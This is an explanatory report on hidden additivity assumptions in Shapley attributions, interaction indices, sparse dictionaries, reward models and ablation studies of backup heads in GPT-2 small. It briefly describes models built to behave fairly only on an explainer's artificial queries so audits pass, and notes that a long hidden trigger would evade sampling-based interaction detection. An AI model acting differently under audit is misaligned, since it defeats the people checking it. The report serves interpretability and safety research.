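# Hidden additivity assumptions in attribution, sparse dictionaries and reward models

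## What it means for effects to add up

The effects of several causes are additive when their joint effect equals the sum of the effects each would have alone. Any difference between the joint effect and that sum is an interaction. Several widely used tools for explaining and training AI systems treat a network's output, its internal state or the quality of an answer as a sum of contributions from separate parts. When can one study the parts separately and trust the sum of the results?

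John Stuart Mill discussed this question long before computers, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*. He used mechanics as an example of effects that add up. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have arrived had the forces acted one after the other. Adding fails in chemistry, Mill argued, since water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. He also described a case that is easy to mistake for interaction, in which a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it. The stream and the drain each still have their full effect, but the drain's effect is negative, so the two sum to zero and the water level stays the same.

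In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) used bricklaying to show when credit can be divided. If two men lay bricks, their contributions can be compared by counting the bricks each has laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and bricks. Work on the wall would stop if either man left, so judging each man's contribution by what happens without him would make each responsible for the whole wall.

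### Where the sums enter

A language model takes a text split into short pieces called tokens. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, then converts these scores into probabilities. The model does this through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers it computes for a given text are called activations. Most layers contain attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. To learn what a head does, researchers often ablate it, meaning they remove or overwrite its contribution, and see how the output changes.

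Activation patching is related to ablation but more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves an activation while the model runs on "The Louvre is in", then writes it into the run on the Colosseum prompt. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation carries information about the landmark.

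In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that fits their choices. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Fitting the reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

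The methods in this report use sums in four ways. Attribution methods score how much each input, component or training example contributed to an output, and the best-known scores, Shapley values, divide the whole output among the inputs. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some reward models add up scores for separate qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and tone. RLHF adds up the judgements of many people, because the usual fitting procedure sums one term per comparison, regardless of who made it.

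### Set functions and pairs

To test whether the effects of parts add up, we need the output for different combinations of those parts. A set function v gives this output as a number for every subset of the parts. With two parts, A and B, v(∅) is the output when neither is present, v(A) and v(B) are the outputs when only one is present, and v(AB) is the output when both are present. The parts may be words in a prompt, heads in a network or items in a marking scheme. The number may be a logit, a reward or the probability that the model refuses a request.

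*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) treats a deep network this way, replacing an absent word with a vector of zeros, a word outside the vocabulary or an average value. For language models, *SPEX* (2025) uses a mask. The six-word sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has 64 masked versions, from the full sentence to six blanks, and the model's output on each version is one value of the set function.

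The choice of filler matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning as an activation, and that patching between two prompts picks up only what differs between them, so comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden will miss a component that handles political leaders in general. So v depends on the text and the choice of filler as well as the network, and two heads whose effects add up with one filler may interact with another. Lewontin similarly complained that the shares of variation statisticians assign to genes and to environment depend on which genotypes and environments the population contains.

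Now suppose that A and B add up. The gain from having both, v(AB) − v(∅), then equals the gain from A alone, v(A) − v(∅), plus the gain from B alone, v(B) − v(∅). The pairwise interaction is whatever remains when one subtracts the two separate gains from the joint one:

I(A,B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

Regrouping the same formula gives [v(AB) − v(A)] − [v(B) − v(∅)], which is what B adds when A is present minus what B adds when A is absent. If B adds the same amount in both cases, the interaction is zero.

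### AND and OR

Two examples show most of the ways effects can fail to add up. A safe that needs two keys is an AND, because neither key opens it alone. A room with two lamps, each bright enough to read by, is an OR.

| Parts present | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| I(A,B) | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

An observer can test the parts one at a time by starting with neither and adding each alone. In the AND case, neither addition does anything, so the observer predicts that adding both will do nothing, but the safe opens. In the OR case, each addition yields 1, so the observer predicts that adding both will yield 2, but the true value is 1.

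The other way is to start with both parts and remove each one separately. In the AND case, each removal lowers the output by 1, which suggests that removing both will lower it by 2, although it can only fall by 1. In the OR case, neither removal changes the output, which suggests that both parts are unnecessary, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0.

| | Sum of separate additions | Sum of separate removals | True joint effect |
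|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive, ½ from each part | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any two parts with interaction I, the effects of adding each part separately sum to the true effect minus I, and the effects of removing each separately sum to the true effect plus I. The two sums are equal only when the parts are additive, and half the gap between them is I. Running both tests is therefore an easy way to check additivity, at least for pairs.

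Researchers who study networks call these two tests denoising and noising. Denoising starts from a run on a corrupted prompt and restores one activation from the clean run, to see whether that is enough to bring a behaviour back. Noising starts from the clean run and corrupts one activation, to see whether the behaviour depends on it. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, denoising A or B alone has no effect when the behaviour requires both (an AND), and noising A or B alone has no effect when either is enough (an OR).

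Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, develop this into a theory of circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out a given task. They divide a circuit into AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, which are the additive case. Noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but can miss branches of an OR, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but can miss branches of an AND. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour therefore needs only one branch of each OR gate. An investigator can delete a circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly and find that the behaviour continues through a branch the circuit left out.

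*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) draws a similar distinction for interventions on a network's weights. In its model, the effect of patching a component depends on how much its activity differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends only on its activity on the receiving input. Without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other. If several components can each produce the behaviour, patching in any one of them succeeds, but removing any one may change nothing.

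*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines interactions on the losses that ablation causes, which reverses the sign for pairs. Removing both halves of an OR causes a loss of 1, while removing either half alone causes a loss of 0, so the interaction is +1. Excess loss from joint removal indicates redundancy.

### Larger sets

With three or more parts, pairs are not enough. The Möbius transform extends the same bookkeeping upwards. One begins with the baseline, v(∅). The term for a single part is what v(A) has beyond the baseline. The term for a pair is what v(AB) has beyond the baseline and the two single terms, which is just I(A,B). The term for a trio is what v(ABC) has beyond the baseline, the three single terms and the three pair terms, and so on. In one line, the term for a set S is

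m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S, including ∅ and S itself,

where |S| is the number of parts in S. For two parts with outputs α, β, γ and δ (neither, first, second, both), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, write the terms out as α, β − α, γ − α and δ − β − γ + α. Adding the terms for all subsets of S gives back v(S). No other set of terms does this for every S, as *shapiq* (2024) notes, adding that game theorists call the terms Harsanyi dividends.

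Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example that shows why the higher terms matter. Three parts contribute 1 each, and a further amount c appears only when all three are present. The output is 0 with no parts, 1 with any one, 2 with any two, and 3 + c with all three. Every pair has an interaction of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so someone who tests each part and each pair finds perfect additivity and predicts 3 for the whole. But the term for the trio is (3 + c) − (2 + 2 + 2) + (1 + 1 + 1) − 0 = c. If c is −3, the output with all three parts is 0.

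*Faith-Shap* (2022) interprets each term of the transform as the weight on an AND, which equals 1 only when every member of its set is present. Every set function is a weighted sum of such ANDs. OR, for example, has weights of +1 for A, +1 for B and −1 for the pair. So we learn very little from being able to write a model as a sum. The model is additive only if the baseline and the terms for single parts are enough to reproduce its output.

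The full list has 2ⁿ terms for n parts, or more than a million for 20 words. *Learning to Understand* (2024) shows that the transform becomes tractable when few terms are nonzero and those terms involve small groups. The choice of building blocks can also reduce the number of terms. A three-way OR takes seven ANDs (+1 for each part, −1 for each pair, +1 for the trio) but only one OR. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes language models with both kinds of term, using AND for words that act jointly and OR for words that supply redundant evidence.

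### Three claims under one name

"Additive" can refer to a model, to a set of scores, or to the rule that produced the scores. A model is additive if all its interactions are zero. A set of scores is additive if the scores sum to the difference between v with every part present and v(∅), a property called efficiency or completeness. A scoring rule is additive, or linear across models, if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list completeness and linearity as separate axioms, both of which constrain the scoring rule, not the model.

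Scores that sum to the total are easy to produce even for a model that is far from additive. Shapley values give each part a score of ½ in the AND, in the OR, and in the additive model where each part contributes ½, so the scores sum to 1 in all three. The scores match because Shapley values split each Möbius term equally among its members, as the derivation in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) shows. Each part receives half of +1 in the AND, while in the OR it keeps its own +1 and takes half of the −1. The scores alone can't distinguish the three models, though the models differ under every one-at-a-time test.

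*Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether scores should sum to the total, since importance itself might be non-additive when inputs interact. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn answer, in effect, that the requirement gives the scores a meaning, because a score of 0.3 then stands for 0.3 units of the change in output. Both points seem right. The requirement is harmless as a way to divide up the total, but problems arise when someone reads a score of ½ as a prediction of the effect of removing that part.

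Linearity across models is no better evidence that a model is additive. The sum of an AND and an OR has outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is additive, although neither the AND nor the OR is. A linear rule gives each part ½ from the AND and ½ from the OR, and the resulting scores of 1 describe the combined model exactly. The Möbius transform is also linear across models, and its purpose is to record interactions. In practice, two heads that form an AND on half of the prompts and an OR on the other half will look additive on average.

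Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, are wary of the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. They say the sum of two games is not especially meaningful, and cite game theorists who call the axiom "mathematically convenient". But they also show that their other two axioms alone allow a rule that gives nothing to parts with no effect and splits the total equally among the rest. Applied to an additive model whose parts contribute 1 and 3, this rule would score both at 2, so linearity is useful at least for additive models.

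### Sums in the state and sums in the behaviour

A network can be additive in one respect and not in another. Mill noticed the same about chemical compounds, which weigh exactly as much as their elements even when none of their other properties is a sum of the elements' properties. In a language model, each attention head adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. This sum is exact by construction, but it doesn't follow that the heads' effects on the output add up.

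Suppose two heads each add 1 to the running total in some direction, for a sum of 2. If a later layer responds only when the total reaches 2, the heads form an AND. If it responds as soon as the total reaches 1, they form an OR. If it passes the total on unchanged, their effects are additive. The sum in the stream is the same in all three cases. A later head may also read what an earlier one wrote, in which case ablating the earlier head changes what the later one adds.

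Some safety conclusions concern only a network's internal state. A researcher may claim that a dictionary of features accounts for what a network represents, which requires the activations to be close to a sum of dictionary directions. A researcher may also claim that a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which requires the weighted sum to separate the two kinds of request. Both claims can be true even if the network's behaviour is not additive, so neither establishes what the network would do if someone removed one of the directions.

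Other conclusions are about behaviour, such as that a component is not responsible for a dangerous answer, that deleting it would remove a capability, or that no single word in a prompt causes harm. These conclusions depend on how parts jointly affect the output. Testing by removal can mislead in the OR case, because a component with a working substitute looks irrelevant. Testing by addition can mislead in the AND case, because two inputs can each pass a safety check and still produce a harmful answer together.

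Rewards are different because the designer may define them as sums. If a reward is defined as accuracy plus clarity plus courtesy, testing the reward will reveal no interaction among the three. But the quality the reward stands for may not be additive. Clear, courteous directions to the wrong town should not score two out of three, and a model trained on this reward may learn to give such directions. When the sum combines different people's judgements, measurement alone cannot settle whether adding is right, because the answer also depends on how much each person's judgement ought to count.

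## Shapley values when a model multiplies its inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are a rule for splitting a profit among players who earn it together. Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the rule in the early 1950s, imagined the players joining one at a time. Each player receives the amount by which the profit changes when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. For n players and a set function v, player i receives

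φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S that does not contain i.

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is how much i adds to the value of S.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every set get equal shares, and the dummy axiom means that a player who never adds anything gets nothing.

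Shapley values give each input ½ in both a two-input AND and a two-input OR, although the interactions are opposite. In an AND, the input that joins last gets all the credit, and in an OR, the input that joins first does. Each input joins first in one of the two orders and last in the other, so averaging over the orders removes the difference between an input that helps only when the other is present and one that helps only when the other is absent.

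### From a prediction to a game

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this rule to a single prediction, with the model's inputs as the players. Kumar and colleagues describe the construction. For a model f and a loan applicant with inputs x, the value of the full set of inputs is the model's output, f(x), and the value of the empty set is the model's average output. SHAP computes the value of any other subset by fixing the inputs in it at the applicant's values and averaging the output over the rest. The Shapley values then divide the gap between this applicant's output and the average output.

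The average over the missing inputs can account for correlations in the data or ignore them. SHAP's definition accounts for them, but KernelSHAP, its general-purpose algorithm, fills in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, so it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and co-workers exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminated on a protected trait when given realistic cases but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's artificial ones. As a result, the explanations made the models look fair.

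Respecting the correlations also has a drawback: the scores then depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose a model's output is the product of A and B, which are independent with mean zero, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. A and B each score ½. If C, an exact copy of B, is added to the list as a third input, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give A a score of ⅔ and B and C ⅙ each, although the output is the same for every real case. If B is a protected trait and C a perfect proxy for it, an auditor who looks only at B will see its score fall by two thirds.

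### Equal scores, unequal effects

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives a small example in which all the inputs are independent, so the choice of average makes no difference. The model is f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, and every input has mean zero. The average output is 0, and the case to explain is (1, 1, 1), where the output is 3. Input x₁ adds 1 whenever it joins. Input x₂ adds nothing if it joins before x₃, because the product still averages zero, and adds 2 if it joins after x₃. It joins before x₃ in half of the orders, so x₂ and x₃ each score 1.

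| Input | Shapley value | Fall in output if set to its mean | Rise in output if raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| x₃ | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

Anyone who reads the equal scores as equal influence will be wrong by a factor of two for x₂ and x₃, whether the input changes slightly or completely.

Kumar and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large when a model is a pure product. Let f be the product of d independent inputs, each with mean zero. If any input is missing, the average output is zero, so the last input added gets all the credit. Each input is last equally often, so each scores f(x)/d regardless of its value. At (0.1, 1, 10), the product is 1 and each input scores ⅓, but adding 0.01 to the smallest input raises the output by 0.1, while adding 0.01 to the largest raises it by only 0.001. The equal scores look less strange for proportional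 changes, since a 1% rise in any input raises the product by 1%.

The exact tie depends on the zero means. For a product of two inputs with mean 1, at the point (2, 3), the scores are 2 and 3 and the slopes are 3 and 2, so the output is less sensitive to the input with the higher score.

Kumar and colleagues connect the problem to the linearity axiom. In a linear model, the Shapley value of an input with coefficient β is β times the input's distance from its mean, which is much more informative than the equal split that the other axioms would allow. But they argue that for non-additive models, Shapley values are as uninformative as the equal split is for linear ones.

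The comparison is fair, but the tie in a pure product comes from symmetry and efficiency, not linearity. All the inputs play the same role in that game, so those two axioms force equal shares. Linearity then carries the equal split over to every model that contains such a product among its terms. The sizes of the inputs have already dropped out by then, because the game includes only the average output for each subset.

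### An impossibility theorem

A score can mislead even without interactions. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so the input scores +2. A person with that score might try to raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum, so any change in x would lower it.

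Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such failures are general for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies efficiency, meaning here that its scores sum to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline, which may be the training data or a single reference such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever f is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. Linearity does not constrain the scores for models with interactions. SHAP satisfies both definitions, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope of the output along a straight line from the baseline to x.

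Suppose a user must choose, from the scores alone, between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one input moves within a small interval around its present value, for example that the output rises or that it falls. For any procedure the user adopts, each hypothesis has a lowest rate of correct answers among the models that fit it. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, which the user could also reach by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

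An example with two loan models, whose only input is income, shows why. Both models output 0.6 for an applicant and 0.5 on average, so completeness fixes the score for income at 0.1 in each. But near the applicant's income, one model's output could rise with income while the other's falls, because the models can differ at other incomes in ways that keep their averages equal. The proof generalises this by showing that, for any behaviour inside the interval and any score, some model has both.

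The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and part of the baseline lies outside the interval.
- The class of possible models includes functions that follow either hypothesis inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

If the user already knows the model is linear, the theorem does not apply, and the scores reveal the slopes. The theorem as stated also does not cover inputs that are only present or absent, such as masked words.

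Since this is a worst-case result, trained networks might be easier to interpret than the theorem suggests, but Bilodeau and colleagues found little evidence of this. Even for the simple models a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the score and the slope differ in sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On tabular data, methods that look only near x sometimes did better, including the plain gradient and LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs around x. On images, none of the methods clearly beat chance. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then answering it directly by changing the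 input and running the model many times.

Shapley values can also mislead when inputs are only present or absent, because the inputs can interact. Suppose v(∅) = 0, v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = −1. A adds 1 when B is absent and subtracts 1 when B is present, so its Shapley value is 0 even though adding it always changes the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. That inference is unsafe, and so is inferring that an input with a score of zero is not responsible for a harmful answer.

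### Shares are not forecasts

A defender of Shapley values can accept all of this, because the scores divide up a difference in output and the axioms don't guarantee that they predict the effect of changing an input. Sivill and Flach accept this for their own example, where equal scores make sense as contributions to the change in prediction. If two people can earn 2 only by working together, they have equal claims on the money, regardless of what would happen if one of them worked a little harder. Kumar and colleagues similarly read the scores as explaining why the output is f(x) instead of the average, but they add that the model may not output the average for any actual case.

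The defence is sound, but accepting it means giving up many of the uses that made the scores popular. Kumar and colleagues cite interviews and a survey by Kaur and co-workers, who found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP scores and still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Someone who wants to know what to change, or whether a model would behave safely without a given input, can't learn that from a fair share.

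### Scores for groups

One remedy, Sivill and Flach's method, tests which inputs interact, groups them and gives each group a single score instead of dividing the credit among its members. In their example, x₁ receives 1, and x₂ and x₃ jointly receive 2. The search takes little compute, since its running time grows roughly as n log n for n inputs. But if every input interacts with some other, the method may produce one large group that receives all the credit.

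The Shapley–Taylor index, due to Dhamdhere and colleagues, keeps the individual scores and adds scores for groups of up to a chosen size k. When k = 2, each input's score is what it adds to the empty set. Each pair's score is its interaction given the inputs that come before both members in a random order of all the inputs, averaged over all orders. The individual and pair scores together still sum to the total.

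This separates cases that have the same Shapley values. For an AND, each input scores 0 and the pair scores +1, while for an OR, each input scores 1 and the pair scores −1. In Sivill and Flach's example, the individual inputs score 1, 0 and 0, and the pair of x₂ and x₃ scores 2.

The index must also assign interactions among more than k inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues add a fifth axiom that keeps these interactions out of the scores for smaller groups, so the index splits each one equally among its groups of exactly k inputs. When k is 2, a three-way interaction of size c therefore adds c/3 to each pair's score. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, adds c/2 to each pair's score, for a total of 3c/2 rather than c. It also gives every pair a score of zero in a majority vote among three people, even though no single vote can pass the motion.

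Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a network that rates film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction involving the negation made up 0.778 of the total change in the output. The exact calculation takes exponential time, so they first used Integrated Gradients to pick out a few influential words and looked for interactions only among those.

*Faith-Shap* builds on the fact that Shapley values solve a regression problem. Among all additive functions that match v on the empty and full sets, they give the one with the smallest weighted squared error on the other subsets. A subset of size s has a weight proportional to 1/[C(n,s)·s·(n−s)], where C(n,s) is the number of subsets of that size, so nearly empty and nearly full subsets get the most weight. Faith-Shap adds terms for pairs, or for larger groups up to a chosen size, and solves the problem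 again. Its solution is the only best fit of this kind that satisfies the group versions of the four Shapley axioms.

Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap can disagree even about the sign of an interaction. *Faith-Shap* considers a team of 11 in which each member adds 1 to the payoff and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction, except that one person working alone earns nothing. The full team earns 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Shapley–Taylor gives each member 0, because a lone worker earns nothing, and must then spread the 5.5 over 55 pairs, at +0.1 each. Faith-Shap gives each member 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the actual −0.1. If friction subtracts 0.2 per pair, the team's total is 0 and every Shapley–Taylor score is 0, while Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.191. A reader of the Shapley–Taylor scores would conclude that colleagues help each other in the first case and that neither members nor pairs affect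 the payoff in the second.

### Finding the few interactions that matter

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million trios, so a method that scores every group is limited to short inputs. Most of those groups probably matter very little. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured pairwise interactions in two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT. The interactions weakened steadily with distance between the words and were often stronger inside idioms than between arbitrary words.

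*SPEX* relies on this sparsity. It writes the model's output as a weighted sum of parities, where the parity of a group of words is +1 if the masked text keeps an even number of them and −1 if it keeps an odd number. Random errors in the output stay small in these weights, whereas they can grow when one computes the AND terms of the Möbius transform directly. The search has three steps:

1. Run the model on masks chosen so that the weights of all possible groups fall into a few hundred bins, each of which reveals only the sum of its weights. Since few weights are large, many bins contain just one large weight.
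2. Repeat the runs with selected words switched between kept and hidden. Each switch flips the sign of a weight or leaves it alone, depending on which words are in the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so the pattern of signs identifies the group even when noise corrupts some of them.
3. Subtract the groups found so far and search the remaining bins again.

At the main setting, SPEX needs 31,488 runs of the model for an input of 93 to 215 parts and 43,008 for one of 974 to 1,992 parts. The number of runs grows slowly with length but is high even for short inputs. For 8 to 11 parts, SPEX uses 16,128 runs, while trying every possible mask would take at most 2,048.

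In the experiments, a small classifier rated 160 film reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 100 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA requires facts from several articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting and sorting. The test was to predict the model's output under 10,000 random masks of each example. The measure, R², is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average output, and negative for anything worse.

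| Task and input length | SPEX | Banzhaf | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
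| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −5.29 |

The poor results in the SHAP column are not a fair test of additivity, because Shapley values give the most weight to nearly empty and nearly full texts, while random masks hide about half of the words. Banzhaf values, which come from the same kind of regression with equal weights, are a better guide to how well any additive explanation can do. By that standard, adding up the effects of individual words works well for short film reviews and poorly for questions that combine facts. On the shortest HotpotQA examples, allowing interactions between pairs raises R² from 0.38 to 0.63, allowing trios raises it to 0.77, and allowing groups of four raises it to 0.84. SPEX's advantage shrinks on longer HotpotQA and DROP inputs, partly because SPEX itself does worse on them.

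Interactions can also change how a person understands a model's output. For "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, while SPEX identifies the double negative. In another test, GPT-4o mini was given a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. Asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

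Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by using a further regularity. On samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the paper took the groups with the largest weights and removed one member at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among those with the largest weights. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains an ensemble of trees to predict the outputs, and computes the parity weights exactly from the trees. Keeping about 200 weights preserves most of the accuracy.

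Butler and colleagues tested this on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 parts. For an input with n parts, they used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂n runs, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a text of 256 words. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, an additive regression that sets most of its weights to zero. LASSO eventually stopped improving with more runs, as one would expect if its remaining error came from interactions and not noise. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same accuracy, and was about three times faster overall on the reviews and five times faster on the images.

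The trees do badly when an interaction has a large weight but none of its smaller subsets do, as Butler and colleagues confirmed on artificial data. Even when the parity weights are nested, single words or pairs may have no effects of their own. For example, a three-way AND has weights of equal size on all of its subsets, although the output changes only when all three words are present.

Long triggers are a more serious problem for safety work. Suppose a model misbehaves only when 20 particular words appear together. A random mask keeps all 20 about once in a million runs, so ProxySPEX's samples would almost certainly never include the behaviour, and its R² on random masks would hardly fall.

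## Attention heads that stand in for one another in GPT-2

The parts of a set function can also be components of the network. To find out which attention heads produce a behaviour, researchers usually remove them one at a time and set aside those whose removal changes nothing. The best-documented failure of this method is in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

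The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification and identified the heads that perform it. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

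One way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice and answer with the one left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before, and induction heads detect the repetition in another way, using previous-token heads. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps later heads from attending to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong.

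The remaining eight heads are backup name movers. They copy the name mainly when the three primary name movers are gone, so finding them required removing all three primaries together. The MLPs, the feed-forward layers that alternate with the attention layers, gave a similar result. The model still performed well when any one MLP after the first was removed, but it could not do the task when every MLP after the first was removed.

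### Removing the heads together

Gong and colleagues measured the redundancy by setting the outputs of heads to zero. On their prompts the intact margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss from joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the separate losses add up to nearly the joint loss, so someone who studied only the primaries or only the backups would find the losses nearly additive. The interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. For random sets of eleven heads, the separate losses added up to about the joint loss.

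Removing the primaries barely changes the margin because the other heads change what they write to the residual stream. Each head's contribution can be measured by how far it favours "Mary" over "John". In the intact model, the primaries contributed 2.52, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. After the primaries were removed, the backups contributed 1.68 and the others 0.39. Both groups rose by a little over 1, so the eight labelled backups account for only about half of the compensation. Much of the rest probably comes from the negative name movers, which have less to counteract once the primaries are gone.

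### Finding heads that matter only after others are gone

The method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of primary heads that the analyst supplies. It then tests every other head twice, once in the intact model and once in the model without the primaries. Each time it records how far the output moves when the head is removed as well. The score is the difference:

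score(u) = D(u, primaries removed) − D(u, primaries present)

D is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't affect D. A head that has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however large that effect is.

By the Möbius transform, the change in a head's effect on the logits is the sum of all its interactions with one, two or three of the primaries. Two tests per head are therefore enough to measure this sum, including the higher-order interactions, without computing each one separately. However, interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

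Measurements on the intact model may not be enough to identify a backup head. Suppose part of the output is q + (1 − q)b, a logical OR in which q is 1 if the primaries are present and b is 1 if the backup is. In the intact model q is 1, so the terms in b cancel. Removing the backup then changes nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to b is zero. Suppose another head has the same activation as the backup but doesn't appear in the formula. Any score computed from a head's own activation, slope and removal effect in the intact model must rate the two heads equally. Yet once the primaries are removed, this part of the output equals b and depends entirely on the backup.

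To test the score on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the primaries and checked where the eight documented backups fell. Backups ranked above other heads in 94.1% of pairwise comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The best attribution method applied to the intact model reached 66.5%, and ranking heads by the effect of removing each alone reached 60.3%. When the team instead removed three heads that weren't primaries, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, accuracy fell to about 40%.

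The ranking is weaker at the top, where only four of the first eight heads are documented backups. A much simpler score did nearly as well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the primaries gave 0.93, without removing any heads. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only information about one head at a time, but it means that 0.665 underestimates how well backups can be identified from the intact model.

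Another experiment tested whether the top eight heads compensate. The team removed the primaries and fixed these heads' outputs at their values from the intact run, so they could not change in response. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Fixing random heads instead lowered it by a further 0.27, a figure that varied widely between runs.

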